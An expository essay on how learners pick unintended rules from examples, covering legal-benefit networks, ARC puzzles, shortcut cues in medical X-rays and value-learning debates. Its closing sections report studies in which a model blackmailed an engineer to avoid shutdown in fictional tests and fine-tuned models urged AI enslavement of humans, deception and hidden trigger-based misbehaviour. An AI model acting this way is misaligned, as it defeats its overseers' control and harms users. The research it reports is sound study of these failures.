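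In a second test, which supports this, Bench-Capon generated cases in which each unqualified claimant failed exactly one condition, so a network could not correctly reject a claimant by detecting some other failure. The networks' scores fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half of these claims qualified, as in the training data, a network that applied only four of the conditions perfectly would have scored 83%.

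Training on cases of this kind helped a great deal. Two of the networks scored about 98% on the single-failure cases, although the one with three layers never learned the task properly. The retrained networks used both of the neglected conditions and applied the correct five-year age gap between women and men. But they still accepted women from age 45 and men from age 50, and their answer about distance changed at 40 miles instead of 50.

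The one-layer network scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after retraining, even though it followed a rule without an age limit before and a rule with one afterwards. This is an example of underspecification where we can look up the right answer.

Bench-Capon thought that most people who applied to a real benefits office would have some chance of qualifying, so unsuccessful claims would tend to narrowly fail one or two conditions. That would make real records more like his second training set. But this assumes that claimants understand the conditions, and someone who doesn't know the rule has no way to check which kind of records she has.

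### More data or different data

The networks of 1993 were small, and 2,400 cases is not many by current standards. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, and also tried 50,000 training cases. They generated data and trained networks fifty times for each version, and the table gives the average accuracy of the network with one hidden layer. In the last two columns, the claimants meet every condition except possibly the one named. Approving everyone would score 42.5% for age and 50% for distance.

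| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age only | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Training on 2,400 single-failure cases was much better for learning the age condition than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. Some claimants in the ordinary cases fail on age alone, but they are so rare that classifying them correctly barely improves a network's performance. More worryingly, anyone who chose between the first and third networks by their score on ordinary cases would choose the first, which follows the worse rule.

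The networks could represent the difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit's conditions to age and distance and removed the irrelevant facts, networks learned both conditions with at least 98% accuracy, even when trained on ordinary cases. With only two conditions, a learner that ignores one of them makes many errors in training, which provide a strong signal for correcting it.

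*Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023), which traces the dataset's history, reports that other programs missed other conditions. One program that learns explicit rules reached high accuracy with rules that left out contributions. Another had particular trouble with distance. Several incomplete rules therefore fit the data well, and the learner's inductive bias determined which one it adopted.

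Možina and colleagues also had trouble with contributions at first, but they let an expert attach reasons to individual decisions. In their example, three people apply for credit. Mrs Brown is rich and blond, Miss White is blond and pays her bills regularly, and Mr Grey is neither rich nor blond and does not pay regularly. Only the two women got credit, so "give credit to blond people" fits all three decisions. If the bank manager adds that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich, the program has to find a rule for her case that mentions wealth. In the benefit task, an expert had to explain only six misclassified cases before the program produced an accurate set of rules. The only remaining flaw was a slightly wrong threshold for distance.

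### A condition that decides four cases in 500

Steging and colleagues then used a real law, because an invented benefit might be unusually easy to get wrong. Under the Dutch civil code, a person must repair the damage he causes by an unlawful act if the act can be imputed to him. It can be imputed if he was at fault, or if he is answerable for it by law or common opinion. There are exceptions, for instance when the act was justified or when the law he broke was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. The researchers described each case by ten yes/no facts, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them.

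The researchers trained three networks on 500 cases, half with the duty and half without. The networks scored between 98.2% and 99.0% on new cases drawn in the same way. To test whether the networks had learned about imputability, the researchers used the 128 cases in which every other condition holds. The act is imputable in 112 of these, because a single ground is enough, and not in the other 16. The networks got all 112 right but also treated many of the other 16 as imputable, 87.5% of them according to the paper. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's reported accuracies of 91.2% to 94.4% on the 128 cases, which imply that the networks misjudged about 45% to 70% of the 16. Even on these lower figures, two of the three networks were wrong about most of the non-imputable cases.

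The reason is again that few cases depend on the condition. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set contains 250 cases without a duty, so on average only about four of them depend on imputability. A rule that ignored imputability would score 99.1% on the ordinary test, slightly better than the networks did. Unlawfulness alone decides 56 of the 912 cases, or about fifteen in a training set. The networks learned it better, though they still misjudged roughly 13% to 22% of the lawful acts in the corresponding test.

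Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which cover practically all the possibilities, made almost no errors of either kind. But a learner that has seen every possible case doesn't need to generalise, and the researchers point out that a simple table of answers would work just as well.

### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues turned this procedure into a general method. They first check that the classifier is accurate enough to be worth examining. Then they build a test set for each condition, in which only that condition varies and all the others hold, and look at the answers as well as the score. They compare the method to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks each component separately. It works with any kind of classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers.

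Varying one condition at a time works only if somebody already knows the rule. A researcher can vary age while holding everything else constant only if she suspects that age matters and knows what else to hold constant. Nobody could list the relevant features for gourmet tuna or a male retina. Conditions can also overlap. In the Dutch law, breaking a statutory duty is relevant both to whether the act was unlawful and to whether the law was meant to prevent the damage, so the test for one has to take account of the other.

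Partial knowledge is still useful, though. *JPO* (2026) presents a method for training language models to predict judgments in criminal cases. Lawyers took 500 test cases and changed one fact in each that should change the outcome, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. They only needed to know the effect of that one change, and did not have to write down all of criminal law. A model trained with the new method changed its prediction in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% after ordinary training on worked examples and 43% before either kind of training.

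Accuracy alone can be even less informative for real judgments than for invented ones. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a language model predicted the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases with 77% to 82% accuracy, depending on the prompt. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have matched the model's accuracy with two of the three prompts and got one fewer case right than the model did with the third. The model did work through most of the steps of the court's legal test, but readers could learn that only from its reasoning.

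### Models that state their own rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave coloured-grid puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for both the output grid and the rule that produced it. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set with 480 test grids that resembles ARC but is simpler. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

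People then sorted the rules into three groups. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the example grids in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average on a sample of 192 rules, so the boundaries between the groups are slightly unclear.

In one puzzle, the correct rule is to delete the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and delete the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the colour numbers are an arbitrary code for presenting the grids as text, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the least frequent numbers, which happened to give the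 right answer.

The table shows the results when the models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code. The last three columns break down only the correct grids. Human volunteers saw pictures, and about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
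| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than the volunteers, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with about 7% of the volunteers' correct grids. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people working from a table of numbers might also have noticed patterns in the numbers.

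When the models received pictures, accuracy fell to 29.2% for o3, 6.9% for Claude and 5.8% for Gemini. Even without a number code in the input, unintended rules made up 27.0% of the rules that fitted the examples, averaged over the 16 concepts, compared with 29.8% in the number version. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the test grids but produced the right grid for only 5.8%, because it often misread the picture or made errors in drawing the answer. Accuracy can therefore underestimate, as well as overestimate, how often a model has the intended rule.

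These findings depend on whether a model's stated rule is the one it used. The model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct, so it is unlikely that the two were unrelated. A model could still have found the grid in one way and described it in another. The stated rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran the models three times on 48 of the test grids, the rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases.

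Beger and colleagues also tested the effect of the number code directly by replacing the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from about 79% to 65%. They suspect that models have adapted too closely to the standard code. Rows of punctuation may simply be harder for a language model to read, but a solver that used the intended rule about objects and colours should have lost less accuracy.

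### One right answer or ten

A wrong rule that gives the right answer on one test by luck is less likely to do so on several. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They made 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked by hand that the examples were enough to infer the rule. They tested eight models with public weights from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Microsoft.

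The best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, produced 63.5% of the grids correctly. It solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. An evaluation with one test grid per puzzle would have given it credit for many rules it could not apply reliably.

The model may still have had the intended rule in some of the other 77% of puzzles. A grid counts as correct only if every cell is right, and a solver that had the intended rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would complete all ten just 35% of the time. On the other hand, if every grid had carried the same independent 63.5% chance of success, the model would have completed only about 1% of the puzzles. It probably applied some of the intended rules reliably, applied others with errors, and in some puzzles used rules that worked only for certain grids.

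Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, and it completed 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples of each and 58.3% when trained on 24. The benefit networks gained far less from a twentyfold increase in ordinary cases. The likely reason is that new grids vary the colours and positions that don't matter, which rules out accidental patterns, while another ordinary claim usually fails several conditions at once and so rules out very little.

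Newer commercial models can state a rule precisely and still fail to follow it. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, each model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%.

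Some of that drop is unavoidable, because five tests give a model five chances to fail. The paper also reports that when a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected here, since a correct program can hardly agree with a wrong answer. It still matters that a model could write out the right rule in one session and sometimes break it in the next, where a different test was given. In such cases, asking which rule the model has is misleading, because the question assumes that one rule is behind all its answers.

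### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

One could argue that a rule that fits every example isn't a mistake, even if the designers intended a different one, because the solver gets only the examples and any set of examples fits more than one rule. Beger and colleagues partly accept this, since they say they don't regard unintended rules as incorrect.

People who know the puzzles well also extend them in different ways. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains a single grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the row. Two research projects have written programs to generate more examples of this puzzle. One keeps to three-by-three grids. The other makes grids of different widths, divides them into three regions and colours each row by the region that contains the odd cell. Both versions fit the original examples. *PotARCin* tested the models' programs on grids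 from the broader project, and only about 3% were still correct. It would be harsh to call the rest mistaken, because nothing in the examples suggested that extension.

But on ConceptARC, the unintended rules did badly even on ordinary test grids from the same puzzles, which most people find easy. The percentages that Beger and colleagues report imply that o3, working from numbers, stated an intended rule about 275 times and got the test grid right in 96% of those cases. It stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples about 137 times, and got the test grid right in only 55% of those. For Gemini, the accuracies were 95% and 54%. This is a practical reason to prefer the kind of rule a person would have meant when predicting the next case.

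The reply is right about rules that agree on every case that will ever arise, as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" do for photographs. One of Claude's rules identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its surrounding box. This rule would have worked on all the test grids for that puzzle, but it would fail on a stack with a sparse shape on top. Whether it is good enough therefore depends on whether anyone will present such a stack.

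The reply fails altogether for the hospital benefit, because the conditions come from the legislation, not from the examples. A 40-year-old doesn't qualify even if no claimant of that age appears in the training data. Bench-Capon adds that a legal decision has to be justified as well as correct. Suppose a 40-year-old woman applies and one of his first networks turns her down because she has too much capital. The decision is correct, but if she spends the money and applies again, the network will approve her claim even though her age still disqualifies her.

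## Why do learners pick up cues that nobody intended?

Bench-Capon's networks left out conditions they needed. A learner can also pick up an irrelevant cue, such as the slate under the tuna, and the simplest reason is coincidence.

### Coincidence

Suppose a teacher labels m pictures, and the learner can check d features that have nothing to do with the concept, such as whether there is a fork on the table. If half of all pictures have a given feature, it matches any one label with probability ½ and all m labels with probability 2^(−m). A feature that is always the opposite of the label predicts it just as well, so the probability that a given feature predicts all m labels is 2^(1−m). On average, d·2^(1−m) irrelevant features predict all the labels.

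The table gives the average numbers for 1,000 irrelevant features. The last column also counts features that get some labels wrong, because a learner might well use one of those instead if the intended feature is hard to detect.

| Labelled examples | Features that match every label | Features that match at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5 | 375 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 109 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 12 |
| 50 | practically none | 0.02 |

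The calculation assumes that the examples are independent draws, and that each feature is unrelated to the label and present in half of all cases. Rarer features produce fewer coincidental matches. If each feature appears in a tenth of pictures and the teacher labels five pictures "yes" and five "no", the average number of perfect matches falls from 2 to about 0.01. Features that tend to occur together, such as forks and knives, don't change the average, but when one matches the labels by chance, the others are more likely to match too.

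The table understates the risk of using twenty examples because it covers each feature separately. A linear probe combines all 1,000 numbers, so it can nearly always reproduce twenty labels exactly, even if the labels are random.

Pretraining helps by making real differences between kinds of things large in the embedding and many accidental ones small. This is probably why the averaging rule of Sorscher and colleagues did much better on a trained network than on one with random weights, even though five pictures offer as many chances for coincidence in both cases. Pretraining helps less with a concept that the embedding barely represents.

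Coincidences are also easy to detect. If the presence of a fork matched ten labels by luck, it will match only about half of the next ten, so a classifier that relies on it will do badly on held-out pictures. The cues in the rest of this section are more troublesome because a classifier that relies on them can still do well on held-out pictures.

### The tank story

The best-known example of a biased collection is a story about the US Army. In Yudkowsky's telling (*Magical Categories*, 2008), researchers wanted a network to find camouflaged tanks. They had a hundred photographs of tanks among trees and a hundred of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It classified all the remaining photographs correctly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs. The researchers' tank pictures all came from cloudy days and their pictures of empty forest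 from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, warns that the tank story may not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions, found no original source. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, the date is anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and the cue is the clouds, the shadows, the time of day or the film processing. The earliest printed version in the essay dates from 1992, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, called the story a legend.

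The tank story probably began with a question from the audience. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk, some fifty years earlier, about a network that could detect tanks. He had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. The essay connects the talk to a real project of the early 1960s, whose researchers processed their aerial photographs in a way that removed overall brightness. If that was the network Fredkin heard about, it probably couldn't have relied on overall brightness.

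The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Programmers now routinely vary the brightness of training pictures, and most networks are pretrained on photographs from thousands of sources. In one study it describes, a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when researchers tested it on another collection of photographs, a serious loss but not a complete failure. The essay questions why people keep repeating a fiction instead of giving real cases, if biased data often makes systems useless. That was a fair challenge, but real cases have since emerged in medicine.

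### Which hospital took the X-ray?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify, with more than 99.9% accuracy, which of these two institutions an X-ray came from.

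A learner can score well by recognising the hospital, without detecting any pneumonia. In the combined collections, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai X-ray above every other one therefore has an AUC of about ½ + (0.91 − 0.20)/2, or 0.86. The network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

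The score might have fallen because Indiana's X-rays are harder to classify. To test whether the network used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues selected training sets in which the two hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, and others in which one had ten times the rate of the other. The tenfold difference raised the score on held-out X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that part of the higher score came from recognising the hospital.

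The early classifiers for COVID-19 had an even stronger cue, the patient's age. Researchers needed X-rays of people without the disease, and many took them from a public collection from a children's hospital in Guangzhou. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that those patients were one to five years old. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a classifier can do very well by telling children from adults.

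In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that several systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues add that a good result on outside data doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the outside data may contain the same ones. For example, two hospitals might both use a portable machine for their sickest patients.

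Other cues are less obvious than a patient's age. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists the patient's position and text printed on the image, and notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. More X-rays from the same sources repeat the same association. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that were each built to respond to only one property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a collection, that property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had put together, but neither was in three collections curated by medical professionals. Each classifier detects only the property it was built for, so those three collections could still contain other shortcuts.

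### Why the easy cue wins

If both the slate and the fish predict the label, a learner could use either. Which one it uses depends partly on how strongly each affects the numbers the learner receives.

Suppose an embedding describes each picture by two numbers. The first is 3 if the plate is slate and −3 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if the fish looks good and −1 if it doesn't. In the training pictures, good fish always comes on slate and bad fish never does, so every yes picture is (3, 1) and every no picture is (−3, −1). A linear classifier that starts with both weights at zero adjusts them in proportion to these numbers at every step, so the weight on the plate is always three times the weight on the fish. The plate's number is also three times as large, so the plate contributes nine times as much to the score. Good fish on a paper plate, at (−3, 1), gets a score proportional to 3 ×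 (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8, and the classifier rejects it.

Further training on the same pictures does not change this ratio. A classifier that compares class averages draws the same boundary, because the averages also differ three times as much in the first number as in the second. Real networks can also change the embedding, which complicates matters, but a similar process seems to operate. The cue that reduces errors fastest shapes the network early, and once few errors remain, there is little left to correct. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

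Networks may find different cues simple than people do. In an experiment published in 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People named the shape about 96% of the time. A standard ResNet50 named it 22% of the time and otherwise went by the texture. Small patches of fur or skin are usually enough to identify an animal in ordinary photographs, so the network had little need to learn outlines. When the researchers retrained it on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless, it chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures rather than from an inability to represent shape.

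### Equally accurate, but not the same

Even the person who trains a network may not control which cue it adopts. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet50 on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the pictures. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test photographs, but more than two points on pixelated versions. They found the same pattern in networks for detecting eye disease, where equally accurate copies differed much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

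The copies evidently relied on somewhat different features, and the ordinary test could not distinguish them. Unlike in the X-ray cases, nobody had put a misleading cue in the data. The training procedure did not specify which features to use, so each copy's features depended on random numbers.

The choice also affects how well a network learns new concepts later. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained many image networks on one set of classes, then tested how well a linear probe on each network could learn classes the network had never seen. Even networks with nearly identical accuracy on the old classes had markedly different results on the new ones, depending on their training settings. The best predictor of poor results was the shape of the clouds of points that the old classes formed in the embedding.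 Networks whose clouds had fewer effective dimensions tended to do worse on new classes.

This fits the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, in which a concept is easier to learn from a few examples if its cloud spreads in many directions. Chou and colleagues compared an older and a newer set of published weights for each of twenty standard networks. The newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet, but in networks where the older set gave clouds with more dimensions and a better arrangement for classification, the older set did better on new datasets. Someone who chose an encoder for few-shot learning by its ImageNet accuracy would therefore sometimes choose the worse one.

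### Learning the labellers' habits

A classifier can also pick up unintended cues from the labels. When people label cases by judgement, it learns whatever influenced them, including preferences they would not defend. An ordinary held-out test can't detect this, because the same people labelled the test cases.

The clearest early case is a computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1980s to decide which applicants to interview. Its author had fitted it to the selection panel's past decisions, and it agreed with the panel's gradings 90 to 95% of the time. Lowry and Macpherson reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988 that it also marked down women and people whose names did not sound European. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview for that reason. The program reproduced a pattern that was already in the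 panel's decisions.

The case is not a pure example of machine learning, because a person worked out the weights by studying the records. It has also become folklore. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a blogger who moves it to St Thomas' Hospital and says a network learned that successful students were usually white, and objects that such a network would be right if white students did succeed more often. That objection doesn't apply to St George's, because the program was fitted to the panel's selections, not to students' later performance.

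### A cue can be present without being used

So far the evidence for an unintended cue has mostly been a change in the classifier's answers. Researchers sometimes look inside the network instead, and they then need to distinguish the information it encodes from the information it uses. An embedding encodes a patient's age if one can work out the age from its numbers, while a classifier uses age if changing that information would change its answer.

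Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025), in *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, trained two networks to detect severe thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber from chest X-rays. They used 11,190 training X-rays, half of them with the condition, and gave the networks no information about age or sex. A ResNet trained throughout on the diagnosis reached an AUC of 0.76, and a vision transformer reached 0.82.

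They then measured how much the networks' internal numbers revealed about each patient. Their method trains a small extra network T to give high scores to true pairs of embedding and age and low scores to pairs in which someone has shuffled the ages. The information that the embedding F carries about the attribute A is at least

I(F; A) ≥ average of T over true pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

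If the embedding and age are unrelated, T can't separate the two kinds of pair, and the bound stays at zero. In the final layers of both networks, age scored highest, followed by sex and then three measurements of the heart.

The study doesn't test whether the networks use age to diagnose patients. The last stage of a classifier can ignore numbers in the embedding by giving them a weight of zero. A higher score also doesn't mean that an attribute is more important. Sex has only two values in these records, so an embedding can carry at most one bit of information about it, but it can carry more about age, which has many values.

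The transformer also shows that a network can encode age without learning it from the diagnosis. Pal and colleagues had pretrained it to fill in hidden parts of about 300,000 X-rays, and they kept it frozen while a small classifier on top learned the diagnosis, so whatever it encoded about age came from the pretraining. Only the embedding of the ResNet, which had been pretrained on everyday photographs, could have changed in response to the diagnosis.

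Some networks can predict race from X-rays, but this doesn't show that a diagnostic network relies on race. In Sharma's glaucoma experiment, matching patients with healthy people gave evidence that one network did use sex.

### Can people teach values by example?

The same difficulty applies to the larger question of whether people could teach an AI system what is good by labelling cases. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then basing a more intelligent machine's goals on this recognition. Yudkowsky replied that the training examples would not settle what counts as a smile.

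Suppose the machine has seen human smiles labelled "yes" and frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled "no". Later it becomes able to build molecular-sized pictures of smiling faces. Its examples fit both a rule that includes these pictures as smiles and a rule that excludes them. Yudkowsky shows how little the examples determine by counting the possible concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and each form could be a "yes" or a "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic training set rules out only a minute fraction of them.

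Hibbard objected that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions more accurately than people do and would certainly not confuse a tiny picture with a human face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he also accuses Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one particular kind of network, when it is a general framework that separates a machine's goals from its means.

Hibbard is right that a capable machine could tell a human smile from a molecular smiley face. Yudkowsky argues that this ability doesn't determine which one belongs under "smile". A person rejects the molecular face because she knows what the machine is for. If she were sorting paintings, she might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling. Some borderline cases also raise moral questions that nobody considered when labelling the examples. For instance, a classifier trained on photographs of living and dead people from ancient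 Greece, if such photographs existed, could not learn from them whether it is right to switch off life support.

The number of possible concepts is the weaker part of the argument, because it means only that a learner needs an inductive bias, not that the bias will be bad. Tenenbaum's players also faced an enormous number of possible rules, but settled on powers of two after seeing four numbers. A language model pretrained on human writing starts with concepts much closer to people's than a learner that treats all 2^(2^65,536) concepts as equally likely, and it can usually explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. But a model can describe a concept correctly without being guided by it, and Yudkowsky was concerned with what the machine would pursue. He adds that even a perfect detector of human smiles would be a poor goal, since a powerful machine could satisfy it by forcing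 people's faces into a permanent smile.

### What learning theory can promise

Jessica Taylor's answer to Yudkowsky, *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* (2015), considers three kinds of mathematical guarantee. The most familiar, the kind behind Haussler's formula, covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, so it does not apply when a machine encounters or creates new kinds of cases.

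In online learning, the cases can come from anywhere, even from an opponent who chooses them to cause errors. The learner judges each case, then hears the right answer. Suppose it starts with a million hypotheses, one of which is correct, and always gives the answer that most of the remaining ones support. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it can make at most about 20 mistakes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The weakness, as Taylor observes, is that nothing limits when the mistakes occur. A small total doesn't prevent one of them from falling on a decision that nobody can reverse.

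Active learning tries to avoid this by asking first. The learner looks for a case on which its remaining hypotheses give different verdicts, and asks a person for the right one. If each question splits the hypotheses evenly, about 20 questions again suffice for a million, and the learner makes no mistakes along the way. But a question that splits them evenly may not exist. Suppose the hypotheses are a basic rule and a million variants, each differing from it on a different single case. Each question then tests only one variant, so if the basic rule is correct, the learner needs a million questions to prove it. The learner could ignore the variants because they are more complicated, but Taylor doesn't know whether this would work reliably.

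All three guarantees also hold only if the right rule is among the hypotheses and the learner and the teacher describe cases in the same terms. A person can judge a decision described in a paragraph of English, but if the machine's own model of the world is incomprehensible to people, somebody still has to translate from that model into English.

*Communicating concepts in value learning* proposes relying less on labels. The learner would first find clusters in a large amount of unlabelled data, and a few labelled examples would then pick out the right cluster, much as they do in a pretrained embedding. A commenter replied with the example of a burrito that contains a tiny self-replicating robot. No labelled burrito contains such a robot, but nothing labelled "not a burrito" does either, so by similarity the dangerous burrito clearly belongs with the good ones. The post's defender then conceded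 that scans of a million burritos might not be enough, and that a learner might need to see people eating burritos, and what happened to them afterwards, before it could represent safety at all.

### The same examples, different values

Experiments with language models show this ambiguity directly. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have that preference because cream cheese is cheap, because it is American, or for no further reason. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by a commitment to affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a commitment to America. After both stages of training, the first copy preferred cheaper things in art, transport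 and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Since the conversations were identical, the documents must have determined how each copy generalized from them.

Examples can also come with reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an older version of Anthropic's model Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in very similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so its explanations seem to have provided information that its actions alone did not. This resembles the bank manager explaining why Mrs Brown got credit,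 except that the reasons here were given as ordinary text rather than as a constraint on the learned rule.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

A model sometimes generalises from its examples much further than its trainers expected. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also produced statements that AI should enslave humans, and a suggestion to hire a hitman in reply to a user who was tired of her husband. On selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none before fine-tuning. With GPT-4.1, the figure was about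 50%.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to express. "Write flawed code" and "harm the user" both fit the 6,000 examples, but when the user has asked for flawed code, the examples no longer support the second rule.

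Later work disputes how the effect arises. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified directions in one model, Qwen2.5-14B, that existed before fine-tuning and seemed to represent a kind of character. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening them in the model without fine-tuning it also produced harmful answers.

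Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning causes a general change in a model's character. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's embedding. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, in the training data while keeping the content cut the harmful effect by about half on average. The internal directions they extracted from models trained on bad medical and financial advice were similar to each other, but had little similarity to those from models trained on insecure code.

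The two findings may be compatible. The Qwen experiment used models that an earlier project had fine-tuned on bad advice, and bad advice on different subjects seems to move a model in a common direction. Both findings suggest that the original model's representation largely determines how far a lesson generalizes.

Some of the reported effects are fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure the misbehaviour almost at once, but this was largely an accident of response length. It reports that once the lengths were equal, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models that look normal after extra training on harmless data may misbehave again when a prompt contains cues from the original training, so they have learned an unintended cue for when to misbehave. However, Zhang, Weckauff and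 colleagues varied the training schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which covers eight models with public weights and thirteen sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and expressed each change as a share of the possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. Model averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on insecure code produced no harmful answers on the eight questions Betley and colleagues used, but it did increase discrimination.

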